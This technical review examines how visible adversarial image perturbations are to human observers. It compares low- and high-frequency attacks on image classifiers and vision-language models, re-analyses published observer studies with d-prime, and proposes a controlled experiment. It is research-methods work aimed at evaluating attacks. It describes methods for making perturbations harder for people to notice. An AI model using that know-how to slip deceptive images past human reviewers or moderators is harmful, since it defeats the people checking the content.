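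Smooth image content seems to be a poor mask in general. *Line drawings as a tool to probe edge sensitivity in natural scenes* (Schmittwilken, Haverkamp and Maertens, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people looked for edges in noise. Noise at 3 cycles per degree hid both coarse and fine edges, while noise at 0.5 cycles per degree had little or no effect on any of them. In the new experiment, 20 people traced the edges they could see in noisy photographs, and the results were broadly similar. These experiments are only indirect evidence about attacks, because they test how well noise hides edges rather than how well a photograph hides the noise-like pattern an attack adds.

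Winkler and Süsstrunk's experiment in *Visibility of Noise in Natural Images* is closer to the attack setting. They added noise to greyscale photographs and asked 13 observers to tell the noisy copy from the clean one, though not every observer saw every image. The screen had 30 pixels per degree. Noise between 5 and 10 cycles per degree was visible at lower energy than white noise, while noise between 10 and 20 cycles per degree needed higher energy to be visible, as the contrast sensitivity function predicts. They tested no band below 5 cycles per degree, so the results don't show which of the three versions of the threshold formula fits best at low frequencies.

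Winkler and Süsstrunk's observers said they looked for the spots where noise was easiest to see. The researchers therefore took the smoothest small square near the centre of each image, where they had added the noise, and compared the spread of its pixel values with the image's noise threshold. For white noise, the correlation between the two was 95 per cent on logarithmic scales. Doubling the spread in the smoothest square raised the threshold by about two thirds. Plain grey had the lowest threshold of all the images.

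People can notice a perturbation that covers the whole image if any part of it is visible. In a photograph of a bird against the sky, they will probably notice it in the sky first, even if the feathers hide it well. Image-wide averages of texture can miss this, and Winkler and Süsstrunk found such averages unhelpful for predicting the thresholds in their study. Thresholds are also higher in brighter areas, and Watson calculates that differences in brightness within one picture can change them by a factor of about three.

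A pattern is sometimes easier to see against similar content. In *Spatial structure, phase, and the contrast of natural images*, Rideaux, West and colleagues (2022) added small edge-like patterns to photographs and asked three observers which of two images contained them. The observers did better when the patterns matched the local structure of the photograph. A second experiment traced this to phase, meaning how the light and dark parts of the pattern line up with those of the background. By changing phase alone, they could make the same pattern easily visible or undetectable. Perturbations that follow the edges of an image could therefore be harder or easier to see than a masking formula predicts, because the formula uses the size of each coefficient but not its sign.

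## Checking the prediction against published attacks

Two early papers on low-frequency attacks disagree about whether people can see the perturbations. Guo and colleagues call theirs imperceptible. Sharma and colleagues found theirs perceptible at an L-infinity size of 16/255 when the frequency cutoff was 128 or lower, while perturbations with the same size limit but no frequency restriction looked imperceptible to them. Much of the disagreement arises because the two groups studied perturbations of very different strength.

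### The smallest perturbations that work

Guo and colleagues measured white-box perturbations with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. It minimises the sum of two terms, one for how strongly the model still favours the correct class and one for the size of the perturbation. In the low-frequency version, they took the DCT of the gradient and dropped every coefficient above the cutoff, which kept the search within the band. The table gives their results on 224-pixel images, with the mean squared error converted to grey levels.

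| Cutoff as a share of image width | Coefficients the attack can change | Mean squared error | RMS change | Success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (unrestricted) | 150,528 | 0.0000278 | 1.3 | 100% |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 0.0000694 | 2.1 | 100% |
| 1/16 | 588 | 0.000161 | 3.2 | 95.5% |
| 1/32 | 147 | 0.000156 | 3.2 | 56.0% |

With a cutoff of 1/8, the attack still succeeds on every image but needs 2.5 times the energy of an unrestricted attack. The smooth perturbation would therefore have to be harder to see at equal energy for the two attacks to end up equally visible. At 1/32, the average perturbation size stops growing, probably because the average excludes failed attacks, which would have needed the largest perturbations.

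Guo and colleagues base their visibility claim for these perturbations on one sample image, shown at several cutoffs. They describe every version as imperceptible and say the perturbations look increasingly smooth when displayed on their own. The claim is believable at these sizes. The smooth patterns in the first table of thresholds also had an RMS change of 2.1, and by the formula they were at 1.0 and 1.4 times threshold on plain grey. A photograph would often hide them, although pooling over a large smooth area could still make them visible.

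Guo and colleagues' query-based attacks allow much larger changes. The boundary attack, for example, starts from an image that the model already gets wrong and gradually moves it towards the original. It counts as successful if the remaining change is at most about 8 grey levels RMS, which allows 14 times the energy of the white-box perturbations at a cutoff of 1/8. Guo and colleagues also call images that meet this limit "imperceptible", so the limit partly defines the word in this part of the paper.

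They call the final difference imperceptible in an attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service, and an earlier stage "reasonably unobtrusive". In examples of attacks on models that compress or simplify the image first, they point out a pattern of colour patches. The average error against those models was still about 0.001 at the end of the run, so many of the finished images must have been near the limit or above it. By the threshold formula, smooth patterns of that size are about 4 to 5 times threshold on a plain background. People would probably see them in a clear sky, though perhaps not in foliage.

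Guo and colleagues also ran a query-based attack with an L-infinity limit of 0.03, or 7.65 grey levels. Its low-frequency and unrestricted versions had almost the same average final strength, about 4.5 grey levels RMS. They compared only the number of queries, though the similar strengths would have made the two versions a good pair for comparing visibility. The cutoff was also half the image width, so the "low-frequency" version could include waves of up to 8 cycles per degree at the 60 cm viewing distance used earlier.

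### Four kinds of frequency mask at 16/255

Sharma and colleagues compared an unrestricted attack with attacks restricted by four masks: the low, middle and high bands described earlier, and a random choice of DCT frequencies. They tried each mask at four sizes, equivalent to low-frequency cutoffs of 256, 128, 64 and 32 on images 299 pixels wide. They tested on 1,000 images.

Sharma and colleagues used the momentum iterative method, which won a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. They ran it for 1 or 10 steps at 16/255 when any wrong answer counted as success, and for 10 steps at 32/255 when the attack had to produce a particular wrong answer. Against defended models, low-frequency perturbations succeeded far more often than unrestricted ones, and perturbations in the other bands generally did worse.

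The visibility finding covers only the low-frequency and unrestricted attacks. It comes from example images at the two budgets, and Sharma and colleagues report no observer ratings. They call low-frequency perturbations "fairly visible" at cutoffs of 128 and below, but say these don't change what the picture appears to show. One example still looks like a standing woman. The next table converts the cutoffs to cycles per degree, again for viewing from 60 cm.

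| Cutoff | Share of coefficients kept | Finest wave along one axis, cycles per degree | Described as perceptible at 16/255 |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 256 | 73% | 14 | No |
| 128 | 18% | 7 | Yes |
| 64 | 4.6% | 3.5 | Yes |
| 32 | 1.1% | 1.7 | Yes |

The change between 256 and 128 is about where the contrast sensitivity function predicts it. A cutoff of 256 still leaves the attack plenty of fine grain, while a cutoff of 128 confines it to frequencies up to and just beyond the peak of human sensitivity. The paper's labels can mislead because they describe the pixel grid, not human vision. At this viewing distance, every pattern in the 128-coefficient "middle" band has at least 10 cycles per degree along one axis, so the "low" band contains all the frequencies that people see best.

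The finding doesn't rank the three visible cutoffs against each other, so it can't show whether the smoothest perturbations, at a cutoff of 32, are harder to see than those at 128. The three versions of the threshold formula differ on this point.

### How much the budgets explain

Sharma and colleagues' method allows an estimate of the strength of their low-frequency perturbations. In the one-step attack, the gradient passes through the mask, and each pixel value then moves by +16 or −16 according to the sign of the result. This produces patches with hard edges, which a second pass through the mask smooths. If the masked gradient's values follow a bell curve, their correlation with their own signs is √(2/π), or about 0.8. At least 0.8² = 64 per cent of the energy then stays in the band, so the RMS change is at least about 13 grey levels.

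That is six times the RMS change of the white-box perturbations that Guo and colleagues made at a cutoff of 1/8, and about 37 times the energy. Both groups could easily be right about their own pictures, because a smooth pattern near its visibility threshold is hard to find in a photograph but obvious in any smooth area at six times the strength. The conflict is with the looser limit of 8 grey levels, where the sizes differ by a factor of only about 1.6.

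The low-frequency and unrestricted perturbations had the same L-infinity limit and probably similar energy, so their budgets do not explain why Sharma and colleagues saw only the low-frequency ones. The unrestricted one-step attack has an RMS change of 16, and Chen and colleagues measured about 12 for attacks with momentum over several steps. In the one-step case, the low-frequency perturbations may even have been slightly weaker.

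The threshold formula supports their observation that low frequencies are easier to see, at least at a cutoff of 128. On plain grey at 60 cm, it puts the most visible coefficient at nearly 4 times its threshold for the unrestricted attack and more than 9 times for the low-frequency one. This assumes that each attack has an RMS change of about 12 or 13 and spreads its energy evenly over the coefficients it may use. Some of the gap arises because the low-frequency attack puts its energy into fewer coefficients. But a high-frequency band with the same number of coefficients reaches only about 3 times threshold, so frequency matters too. Their random mask also keeps the number of coefficients fixed but spreads them over the whole frequency range, so it would be a useful further control if someone rated the images.

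### Whether unrestricted attacks are invisible at 16/255

By the same calculation, unrestricted perturbations at 16/255 should also be visible in the smooth parts of a picture. Sharma and colleagues say they are imperceptible even at 32/255, which is hard to believe. Tests with observers suggest otherwise. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), observers spotted over 80 per cent of altered images at 8/255. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), observers flagged 42 per cent of the images from one attack at 16/255.

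*Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) had reached a similar conclusion, also by looking at examples. It reported that evenly spread sign noise becomes visible at about 15 grey levels. A second attack concentrated its changes on the object in the picture, and its perturbation became visible only when the largest change to a pixel reached about 100. The average change per pixel was then also about 15.

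The size of the pictures may partly explain these generous verdicts. A 299-pixel image printed 3 cm wide and viewed from 50 cm covers about 3.4 degrees of the reader's visual field. At that size, more than 80 per cent of the coefficients that an unrestricted attack can change lie above 20 cycles per degree, where people see very little. With a cutoff of 32, the finest waves are at about 4.5 cycles per degree, close to where people are most sensitive. A small figure therefore makes fine grain hard to see but shows smooth patches at nearly their most visible size. The same reader might notice both if the image filled a screen.

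The two papers are weak evidence about human vision because their authors knew which images they had altered, chose the examples themselves and did not fix a viewing distance. Their observations fit the predictions well enough to take seriously, but neither paper measures how much more visible low-frequency perturbations are than high-frequency ones.

### Following the smoothness of the photograph

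Attack designers have reached opposite conclusions about how to hide a perturbation. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues argue in *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019) that a perturbation should be smooth where the photograph is smooth, noisy where it has texture, and sharp only at edges in the photograph. A DCT cutoff can't do this because it doesn't depend on what is in the photograph. A smooth patch of colour may run across the outline of a face and into the sky behind it, where it looks out of place.

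Their method treats each pixel as a point in a network. A link between two pixels has a large weight w if the pixels are close together and similar in colour. Starting from any perturbation z, the method finds the perturbation r that minimises

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,\|\hat r_i-\hat r_j\|^2+(1-\alpha)\,\|r-z\|^2 ,$$

where r̂ is r with each pixel's value divided by the square root of the total weight of its links. The first term penalises differences between similar neighbours, and the second keeps r close to z. If 𝒲 is the matrix of weights after the same scaling, the solution is

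$$r=(1-\alpha)(I-\alpha\mathcal W)^{-1}z=(1-\alpha)\sum_{k\ge0}\alpha^k\mathcal W^k z .$$

Each power of 𝒲 spreads the perturbation one link further, so r is a weighted average over walks of every length through the network. For ImageNet pictures, Zhang and colleagues set α to 0.997, which makes the average walk about 330 steps long. If each step goes to an adjacent pixel, a random walk of that length ends about 18 pixels from its start. The perturbation therefore changes gradually across a clear sky. At the edge of a building, the links are weak, so few walks cross it and the perturbation can change abruptly. A final rescaling keeps the overall strength from shrinking.

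Building this step into the Carlini-Wagner attack restricts the search to perturbations that follow the image. On InceptionV3, a standard image classifier, the average L2 norm of the perturbations fell from 4.91 to 3.00, while the success rate stayed at 99 per cent. At the model's usual input size of 299 by 299 pixels, this is a drop from about 2.4 to 1.5 grey levels RMS.

Zhang and colleagues were surprised that an extra constraint made the perturbation smaller. The drop may be due more to the original attack than to smoothness. A version of projected gradient descent with an L2 budget needed a norm of only 1.80 without smoothing. Adding a simpler form of smoothing raised the norm to 2.10 and lowered the success rate from 100 to 96 per cent.

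The case for the method therefore rests mainly on appearance. Zhang and colleagues show one example where the smooth perturbation has a larger norm than the ordinary one but is "totally invisible, even when magnified". Their magnification subtracts a local average from the image and divides by a measure of local variation, which brings out faint grain in flat areas very well. But a slow change of brightness across a flat area mostly ends up in the local average, so the subtraction removes most of it. This makes the test too easy for the smooth perturbations they propose. They ran no study with observers, and at 1.5 grey levels many perturbations would be hard to see anyway.

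The idea still has good support from vision science. Flat areas provide little masking, so grain is easy to see there, while a slow gradient is harder to notice because it has no edges. Where the perturbation must have edges, they fall on edges already in the photograph. The method should work best at small budgets on pictures with large smooth regions and some texture. Smooth colour changes could become visible as the budget grows, since people are most sensitive to colour contrast at low frequencies.

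It also needs an image that the attack can change in enough different ways. One of the largest perturbations that Zhang and colleagues found was for an image of flat stripes. Each stripe allows little more than a single uniform change, so the attack could use only a few patterns, and these had to be strong.

### Moving the change to high frequencies

Other designers avoid smooth, low-frequency changes. *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (2025) attacks models that describe images in words, and alters only middle and high frequencies because low-frequency changes were perceptible. It attributes their visibility to the concentration of image content at low frequencies. This suggests that the low-frequency changes may also have altered pixel values more, so the comparison may not have been at equal strength. *DASH* (2025) describes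 two earlier attacks built on a similar idea: SSAH, which penalises low-frequency changes, and AdvDrop, which removes fine detail that people cannot perceive.

Hiding a perturbation in high frequencies should work if they are high enough for the way people view the picture, but the perturbation is much more likely to be noticed when a viewer zooms in or leans closer. Including middle frequencies is also risky, since they may already be close to the peak of human visual sensitivity.

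*SRAP* makes the opposite choice for face photographs. It treats high-frequency structure as the part people notice, and removes much of it by simplifying the perturbation at every step. Its definition of "high" partly explains the difference. *SRAP*'s high frequencies start at about 9 cycles per degree when the image is viewed from 60 cm, or 4.6 from 30 cm, while the 2025 attack on vision-language models puts its high range in the top 15 per cent of frequencies. Someone looking closely at a portrait could easily see the lower part of what *SRAP* calls high-frequency noise.

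*SRAP* doesn't establish whether frequency is responsible for its measured gains. All the methods it compares on 512-pixel faces have the same L-infinity limit of 12/255, but its reported signal-to-noise ratios imply an RMS change of about 3.6 grey levels for the new method, 6.1 for its closest rival and around 9 for the other four. The new method also leaves 70 per cent of pixel positions unchanged. Restricting a perturbation of 9 grey levels to the remaining 30 per cent would reduce its RMS change to about 5 without any change in frequency. Much of the improvement in appearance probably comes from lower energy and a smaller area.

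A more recent attack, *IDATA* (2026), also favours smooth changes but makes them inside a diffusion model, a type of image generator. It perturbs only the low-frequency part of the model's internal representation. According to the paper, this suppresses high-frequency artefacts and gives a better balance between visual quality and success on other models. Low frequencies in that representation need not correspond to low frequencies in the finished picture, so the method is only loosely comparable with a DCT cutoff.

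### Images 32 pixels wide

The contrast between smooth and grainy perturbations is smaller on CIFAR-10. An image 32 pixels wide can hold at most 16 cycles along each axis, about as many as the smoothest perturbations that Sharma and colleagues tried on 299-pixel images. In a white-box test on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, lowering the cutoff from 32 to 8 reduced the attack's success rate from 54.6 to 37.0 per cent.

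The effect on visibility comes mainly from enlargement. In the earlier example of a picture stretched to 224 screen pixels, the finest waves had about 2.4 cycles per degree, and a cutoff of 8 corresponds to about 0.5 cycles per degree. Both are below the frequency where sensitivity to luminance usually peaks. The grainy perturbation may be about as visible as the smooth one or easier to see, depending on which threshold curve is right.

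At its original size, a CIFAR-10 image covers only about one degree of visual angle, and its finest waves are at about 16 cycles per degree. The smooth perturbation should then be easier to see than the grain, but few people inspect pictures that small. Enlarging the image by turning each pixel into a sharp-edged square adds higher frequencies, which can make either perturbation more visible. Experiments on CIFAR-10 are therefore a poor guide to how visible low-frequency attacks are on larger photographs.

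### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

A fairer test would show people perturbations from different bands at the same strength. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) comes close. It shows a grid of copies of one picture, with noise added from several frequency bands at several strengths. At each strength, the RMS change is the same in every band, so readers can compare frequencies directly. But the noise is random rather than optimised to fool a model, and the experiment measured how robust models were to it, without collecting ratings from people.

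A second grid in the same paper shows the picture with each band of its own content weakened, again at a matched RMS change. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues remark that the added noise is more noticeable than this filtering because the noise covers the whole picture evenly, regardless of its content, whereas filtering changes only what is already there. This observation is also informal, but it supports the idea that a perturbation is easier to hide when it follows the image's content.

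*Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) studies perturbations meant to stop software from recognising faces. On 300 photographs, it compares low- and high-frequency perturbations, either concentrated on the face or spread over the whole frame, using the same optimiser and an average budget of 16/255 throughout. This design would suit a visibility test, but the paper measures how well the protection survives changes to the image. When the perturbation was spread over the frame, shifting the image by half a pixel reduced protection by 31.2 percentage points for the high-frequency version and only 0.4 for the low-frequency version. These results give designers a reason to choose low-frequency perturbations whether or not they are easier to see.

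*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence on visibility. The attack changes the compressed representation that an image generator uses, so its perturbations are mostly low-frequency. Eight people saw one image at a time and said whether it was original or modified. They judged 91.5 per cent of untouched photographs to be original, compared with 19.0 per cent of images from this attack and 19.2 and 11.5 per cent of images from two attacks that work directly on pixels.

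The low-frequency images were no easier to spot than those of either rival, even though their perturbations were probably stronger. Shaar and colleagues set a target of 16/255 but only penalised larger changes, and their signal-to-noise ratio implies an average RMS change of about 20 grey levels. If the pixel-based attacks kept to the usual limit of 16/255, their RMS change was at most 16. The comparison is therefore some evidence that smooth perturbations are not much more visible than grainy ones of equal strength.

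That evidence is limited, because people spotted more than 80 per cent of the images from all three attacks. When nearly everything is visible, a yes-or-no question can't show which perturbation is more obvious. Compressing and rebuilding an image with the same generator also altered it by about 13 grey levels RMS even without an attack, and observers may have noticed lost detail as well as smooth patches. A test at 2 to 8 grey levels would be more informative, because the predictions and the claims of Guo and colleagues are most uncertain in that range.

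## Measuring visibility with human observers

At a budget of 8/255, observers noticed more than 80 per cent of the attacked images in one recent study, 61 per cent in a second and 27 per cent in a third. The studies used different tasks as well as different attacks, so these figures don't measure the same thing.

Such studies usually give observers one of three tasks. In a comparison task, observers see the attacked image beside the original and look for a difference. In a single-image task, they see one picture and judge whether someone has altered it. In a naming task, they say what the picture shows.

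A perturbation can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose it makes the left half of a beach photograph slightly warmer in colour. Someone who can see the original alongside would probably notice. Someone who can't might take the tint for evening light, and both would easily recognise a beach. Smooth perturbations may therefore be harder to notice in single-image tasks than in comparisons, whereas grain in a clear sky can look wrong even without the original.

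The right task depends on the threat model. A website moderator sees only the uploaded picture, so a single-image task fits. A photographer who keeps the original files can compare them with the perturbed versions, so a comparison task fits.

### Chance level, false alarms and d-prime

In a forced-choice task, such as the grating experiments described earlier, the observer has to pick one of the options even if they all look the same. With m options, someone who sees nothing will be right in 1/m of the trials on average, which is the chance level.

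A single-image task has no fixed chance level because people differ in how readily they call an image altered. Someone who calls every image altered will catch every attack. The share of attacked images that people flag (the hit rate) therefore means little without the share of clean images that they flag (the false-alarm rate).

The sensitivity index d-prime combines the two rates. It assumes that every image gives the observer some impression of having been altered, and that the observer says "altered" when this impression is strong enough. For clean images, the strength of the impression follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For attacked images, the curve has the same width but is centred d′ higher. A cautious observer will have fewer hits and fewer false alarms than a bold one, but the distance between the curves is the same for both:

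$$d' = z(H)-z(F) .$$

Here H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a proportion p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A hit rate of 80 per cent gives a d-prime of 2.1 if the false-alarm rate is 10 per cent, but only 1.1 if it is 40 per cent.

The same model covers a forced choice between two images, where the observer picks the one that gives the stronger impression. The difference between two impressions has a standard deviation of √2, so the proportion of correct answers is

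$$P=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt2}\right) ,$$

where Φ is the inverse of z. A d-prime of 1 corresponds to 76 per cent correct. This formula makes it possible to compare results from the two kinds of task, at least roughly.

### Faces shown beside the original

Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, tested whether people could see perturbations meant to stop image generators from learning a person's face from a few photographs. Twenty-six volunteers each saw 30 pairs of face photographs at each of three perturbation budgets, giving 780 judgements per budget. Each pair contained an original and its perturbed copy, and the volunteers either picked the perturbed one or answered that the two were the same.

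Human observers were right 35 per cent of the time at 4/255, 60.8 per cent at 8/255 and 88.3 per cent at 16/255. Xu and colleagues treat 35 per cent as chance performance because there were three possible answers, and conclude that images perturbed at 4/255 are visually indistinguishable from the originals.

That conclusion is too strong, because "both the same" was never the right answer. People who saw nothing and always picked an image would have scored 50 per cent, while people who answered "the same" whenever they saw no difference would have scored zero on those pairs. A score of 35 per cent could therefore come from people who saw nothing, chose "the same" in 30 per cent of pairs and guessed in the rest. It could also come from people who saw the perturbation in 35 per cent of pairs and answered "the same" in the rest.

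Without the number of "same" answers, we can't tell which explanation is closer to the truth and can only set limits. If every error was a "same" answer, and the volunteers had been made to guess on those pairs instead, they would have been right about 67 per cent of the time at 4/255 and 80 per cent at 8/255, which correspond to d-primes of about 0.6 and 1.2. The perturbation at 4/255 was clearly hard to see, but the study doesn't show that it was invisible.

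A better version would remove the third answer, or keep it and include pairs of identical images. These pairs would also give a false-alarm rate.

### Single images at 8/255 and 16/255

The figure of over 80 per cent comes from *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*. Its survey of 330 people used bird photographs of 224 × 224 pixels and perturbation budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Participants first saw a clean image next to one perturbed at 8/255, then another clean image next to one perturbed at 1/255, so they knew what to look for and how faint it could be. Each person then judged 50 images. Participants missed most perturbations at the smallest budgets but flagged a majority at 4/255.

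Two features of the design probably raised the hit rate. First, the 50 images were ten photographs in five versions each, one clean and four attacked. Someone who had already seen a bird with a smooth background could notice grain when the same photograph came up again. Second, 80 per cent of the images were attacked, and people who come to expect many altered images tend to say "altered" more often, which raises false alarms as well as hits. The hit rates in this survey are therefore best compared with the rate at which the same people flagged clean images.

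People noticed perturbations from M-Attack-V2, which targets models that answer questions about images, much less often. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, participants labelled 25 attacked and 25 clean images as "perturbed" or "clean". At 16/255, ten groups of users flagged an average of 42 per cent of the attacked images and 2 per cent of the clean ones. At 8/255, they flagged 27.4 per cent of the attacked images and 6.9 per cent of the clean ones.

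These false-alarm rates change the picture. At 16/255, d-prime is about 1.85, and people with that sensitivity would pick the attacked image out of a pair about 90 per cent of the time. The paper stresses that 58 per cent of attacked images passed the human check, but this was largely because the participants were cautious. They almost never accused a clean image. (The estimate is sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 4 per cent, d-prime would be about 1.55.)

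At 8/255, d-prime is about 0.9. Participants became less cautious when the perturbations were fainter, so the drop from 42 to 27.4 per cent understates how much harder the task was.

The next table gives d-prime for this study and for the one by Shaar and colleagues, whose attack produces mostly low-frequency perturbations. DiffAttack also uses an image generator, while GI-FGSM and P2FA change pixels directly.

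| Attack | Attacked images flagged | Clean images flagged | d-prime |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| M-Attack-V2 at 8/255 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 0.88 |
| M-Attack-V2 at 16/255 | 42% | 2% | 1.85 |
| DiffAttack | 43% | 8.5% | 1.20 |
| Latent Transfer Attack | 81% | 8.5% | 2.25 |
| GI-FGSM | 80.8% | 8.5% | 2.24 |
| P2FA | 88.5% | 8.5% | 2.57 |

Observers flagged M-Attack-V2 at 16/255 and DiffAttack about equally often, but judging by d-prime, M-Attack-V2 seems to have been considerably easier to tell from clean images. With so few observers, the second decimal of each d-prime means little. Pooling answers from observers with different cutoffs for flagging an image tends to lower d-prime a little.

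### A ranking of four attacks

The M-Attack-V2 paper includes a second study, whose percentages are easy to mistake for detection rates. Ten participants each saw 40 attacked images, ten from each of four attacks at 16/255. The researchers told them, falsely, that exactly half the images were perturbed and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed.

Participants picked 84 per cent of the images from AnyAttack, 54 per cent from SSA-CWA, 32 per cent from M-Attack-V2 and 30 per cent from its predecessor, M-Attack. Since everyone had to pick half the images, the four rates must average 50 per cent. Each would have been about 50 per cent whether all four attacks were invisible or all were equally obvious. The rates therefore rank the attacks by visibility but don't measure how often people would detect any of them.

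The ranking is still useful because the paper also reports the size of the perturbations. In its main comparison, the RMS change is about 14.5 grey levels for AnyAttack, 15.3 for SSA-CWA, 11.2 for M-Attack-V2 and 9.2 for M-Attack. People most often picked the two attacks with the largest perturbations, so size explains part of the difference. But they picked SSA-CWA far less often than AnyAttack, even though its perturbations are slightly larger. Something about the pattern must matter too, such as its frequency, its colour or where it falls in the picture, but the study doesn't separate these factors.

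### What confounds the low-frequency result

GI-FGSM perturbations and the low-frequency perturbations of Shaar and colleagues had almost the same d-prime, even though the RMS change was about 13 grey levels for GI-FGSM and about 20 for the low-frequency perturbations. It is doubtful that smoothness explains this, because the comparison has confounds.

The image generator damages images even without an attack, which may have made the low-frequency perturbation look more visible than it was. Passing the clean images through the generator too would have removed this difference between the clean and attacked images.

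The location of the changes is another confound. The low-frequency attack concentrates its changes on the main object, while the pixel-based attacks spread theirs over the whole frame. Texture on the object can hide changes that would be obvious in the background, which could make the low-frequency perturbation look less visible.

DiffAttack shows how much such factors can matter. Its RMS change was about 17 grey levels, more than either pixel-based attack, but people flagged its images only about half as often. Neither the norm nor the use of an image generator predicts the ranking in this study. Shaar and colleagues call their eight-person study a directional signal, which seems fair.

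### Ratings and attention checks

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) offers a more careful protocol for single-image tasks. They designed it for unrestricted attacks, which recolour or regenerate a picture without a limit on the pixel norm, but most of it would also suit norm-limited attacks.

Participants must first read five colour-blindness plates correctly. This check is useful for low-frequency perturbations too, since these often appear as patches of colour. Participants then see six pairs of images and must identify the edited image in at least five pairs.

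In the main part, each person rates 50 real and 50 attacked images on a five-point scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The software draws the images at random from nearly 3,000 photographs, so a participant sees, on average, fewer than one photograph in both versions. This largely avoids the memory problem in the bird survey.

Six more images serve as attention checks. Three are so badly corrupted that anyone looking at them should rate them as modified, and three contain a written instruction to choose a particular answer. Fazlija and colleagues exclude anyone who fails two or more. All six appear in the first three-quarters of the session so that people aren't penalized for getting tired near the end. Of 599 people invited to their studies, 346 provided usable data.

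The scale also gives more information than a yes-or-no answer. A researcher can count only "definitely modified" as a detection, then add "probably modified", and so on. Each cutoff gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. These pairs of rates trace a curve, and the area under it estimates how often the observer would be right in a forced choice between two images.

Fazlija and colleagues also use an equivalence test, which an attack passes only if the data rule out a difference of 0.2 points or more, in either direction, between the average ratings of real and attacked images. This avoids the common mistake of treating the lack of a significant difference as evidence of invisibility, when a small study may have had too few observers to detect one.

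All six attacks tested failed, with rating gaps of 1.1 to 2.7 points. Real images had average ratings of 0.9 to 1.0 in the studies of four attacks, but only 0.6 and 0.7 in the other two, where the attacked images looked more real and participants were less sure about all the images. Participants in the M-Attack-V2 study showed the same shift when the perturbation budget was smaller. Experimenters should therefore collect new ratings of real images for each attack instead of reusing an old baseline.

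The protocol excludes people on phones and tablets, but it does not control screen resolution or viewing distance, which are the most important factors to control when comparing the visibility of different frequencies.

### Naming objects in filtered noise

*Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that does vary frequency at equal strength, but with random noise and a naming task. The researchers converted photographs to grey, reduced their contrast to 20 per cent, and added noise from one of seven bands, each one octave (a doubling of frequency) wide, with centres from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image. The noise had four strengths, from 5 to 41 grey levels RMS, and some images had no noise.

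Fourteen people and 76 neural networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. The people had no time limit. For each band, the researchers found the noise strength at which accuracy fell to 50 per cent, compared with a chance level of about 6 per cent. If weak noise in a band was enough to do this, the observer must rely on information in that band. The researchers fitted a bell curve to the results and called it the observer's channel.

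The human channel was about one octave wide, from roughly 28 to 56 cycles per image. Earlier experiments had found the same width for letters and gratings. The networks' channels were two to four times as wide and extended further in both directions, so noise at some high and low frequencies disrupted the networks while people could still name the object.

The experiment measures which noise interferes with naming the object, so the human channel is not a visibility curve. Noise at 1.75 cycles per image and 41 grey levels RMS covers the picture in large, obvious dark and light blotches, yet people can still recognise a bear behind them.

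Contrast sensitivity describes how well people detect patterns at each spatial frequency, while the channel is the band of frequencies they use to identify what a picture shows. The two curves are easy to confuse because they can peak in the same place. On a 224-pixel image viewed from 60 cm, the channel runs from about 4 to 8 cycles per degree, close to the usual peak of contrast sensitivity.

The human frequency channel helps explain why visible low-frequency attacks leave the content of a picture clear. A perturbation with a cutoff of one eighth of the image width lies below the human channel but can fall within a network's. The network may then fail while a person sees both the patches and the object behind them.

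A narrower channel doesn't seem to make a system robust, though. Subramanian and colleagues found that adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, widened the network's channel further. Shao, Ren and colleagues tested this in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) by training networks to rely on the human channel. This did not improve robustness and sometimes reduced it. Training them to rely on low frequencies helped only modestly.

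### An experiment to isolate frequency

None of the studies described so far tested whether people can see adversarial perturbations that differ in frequency but have the same norm. Winkler and Süsstrunk's noise test and the matched grid by Hernández-Cámara and colleagues come closest, but both used random noise. Running such a test with adversarial perturbations would take fairly few resources.

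Measuring visibility should begin with a comparison task, because this kind of task is the most sensitive and has a clear chance level. The observer sees the original image at the top of the screen and two images below it, one an exact copy and the other perturbed, and has to pick the perturbed one. All three images stay on the screen together, so the perturbation doesn't flicker.

Three spatial-frequency bands would cover the main predictions: below 2, 4 to 8, and above 12 cycles per degree. The attack should use the same number of DCT coefficients in each band, chosen at random where a band contains more than that number. As with any matched bands, the comparison should rely on measurements of the finished image.

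Accuracy rises steeply with perturbation strength around the visibility threshold, so testing widely spaced strengths wastes trials. A short pilot gives a rough threshold for each frequency band. Five levels from half to twice that threshold, each about 1.4 times the one before, then cover most of the rise. The results give the RMS change at threshold for each band and a curve that predicts accuracy at any RMS change between the tested levels.

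**Random controls.** Adversarial perturbations might be more or less visible than noise with the same spectrum because they follow the content of the picture. To test this, the experimenter can randomly flip the signs of each perturbation's DCT coefficients, using the same flips in all three colour channels. This keeps the L2 norm and the energy at every frequency the same but moves the light and dark parts. A perturbation made for a different photograph is a useful second control because it keeps the shape of the pattern and removes only its fit to the picture.

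Half of the photographs should contain a large smooth area, and the rest should have texture nearly everywhere. Winkler and Süsstrunk's measure, the spread of pixel values in a photograph's smoothest small square, is a good way to sort them.

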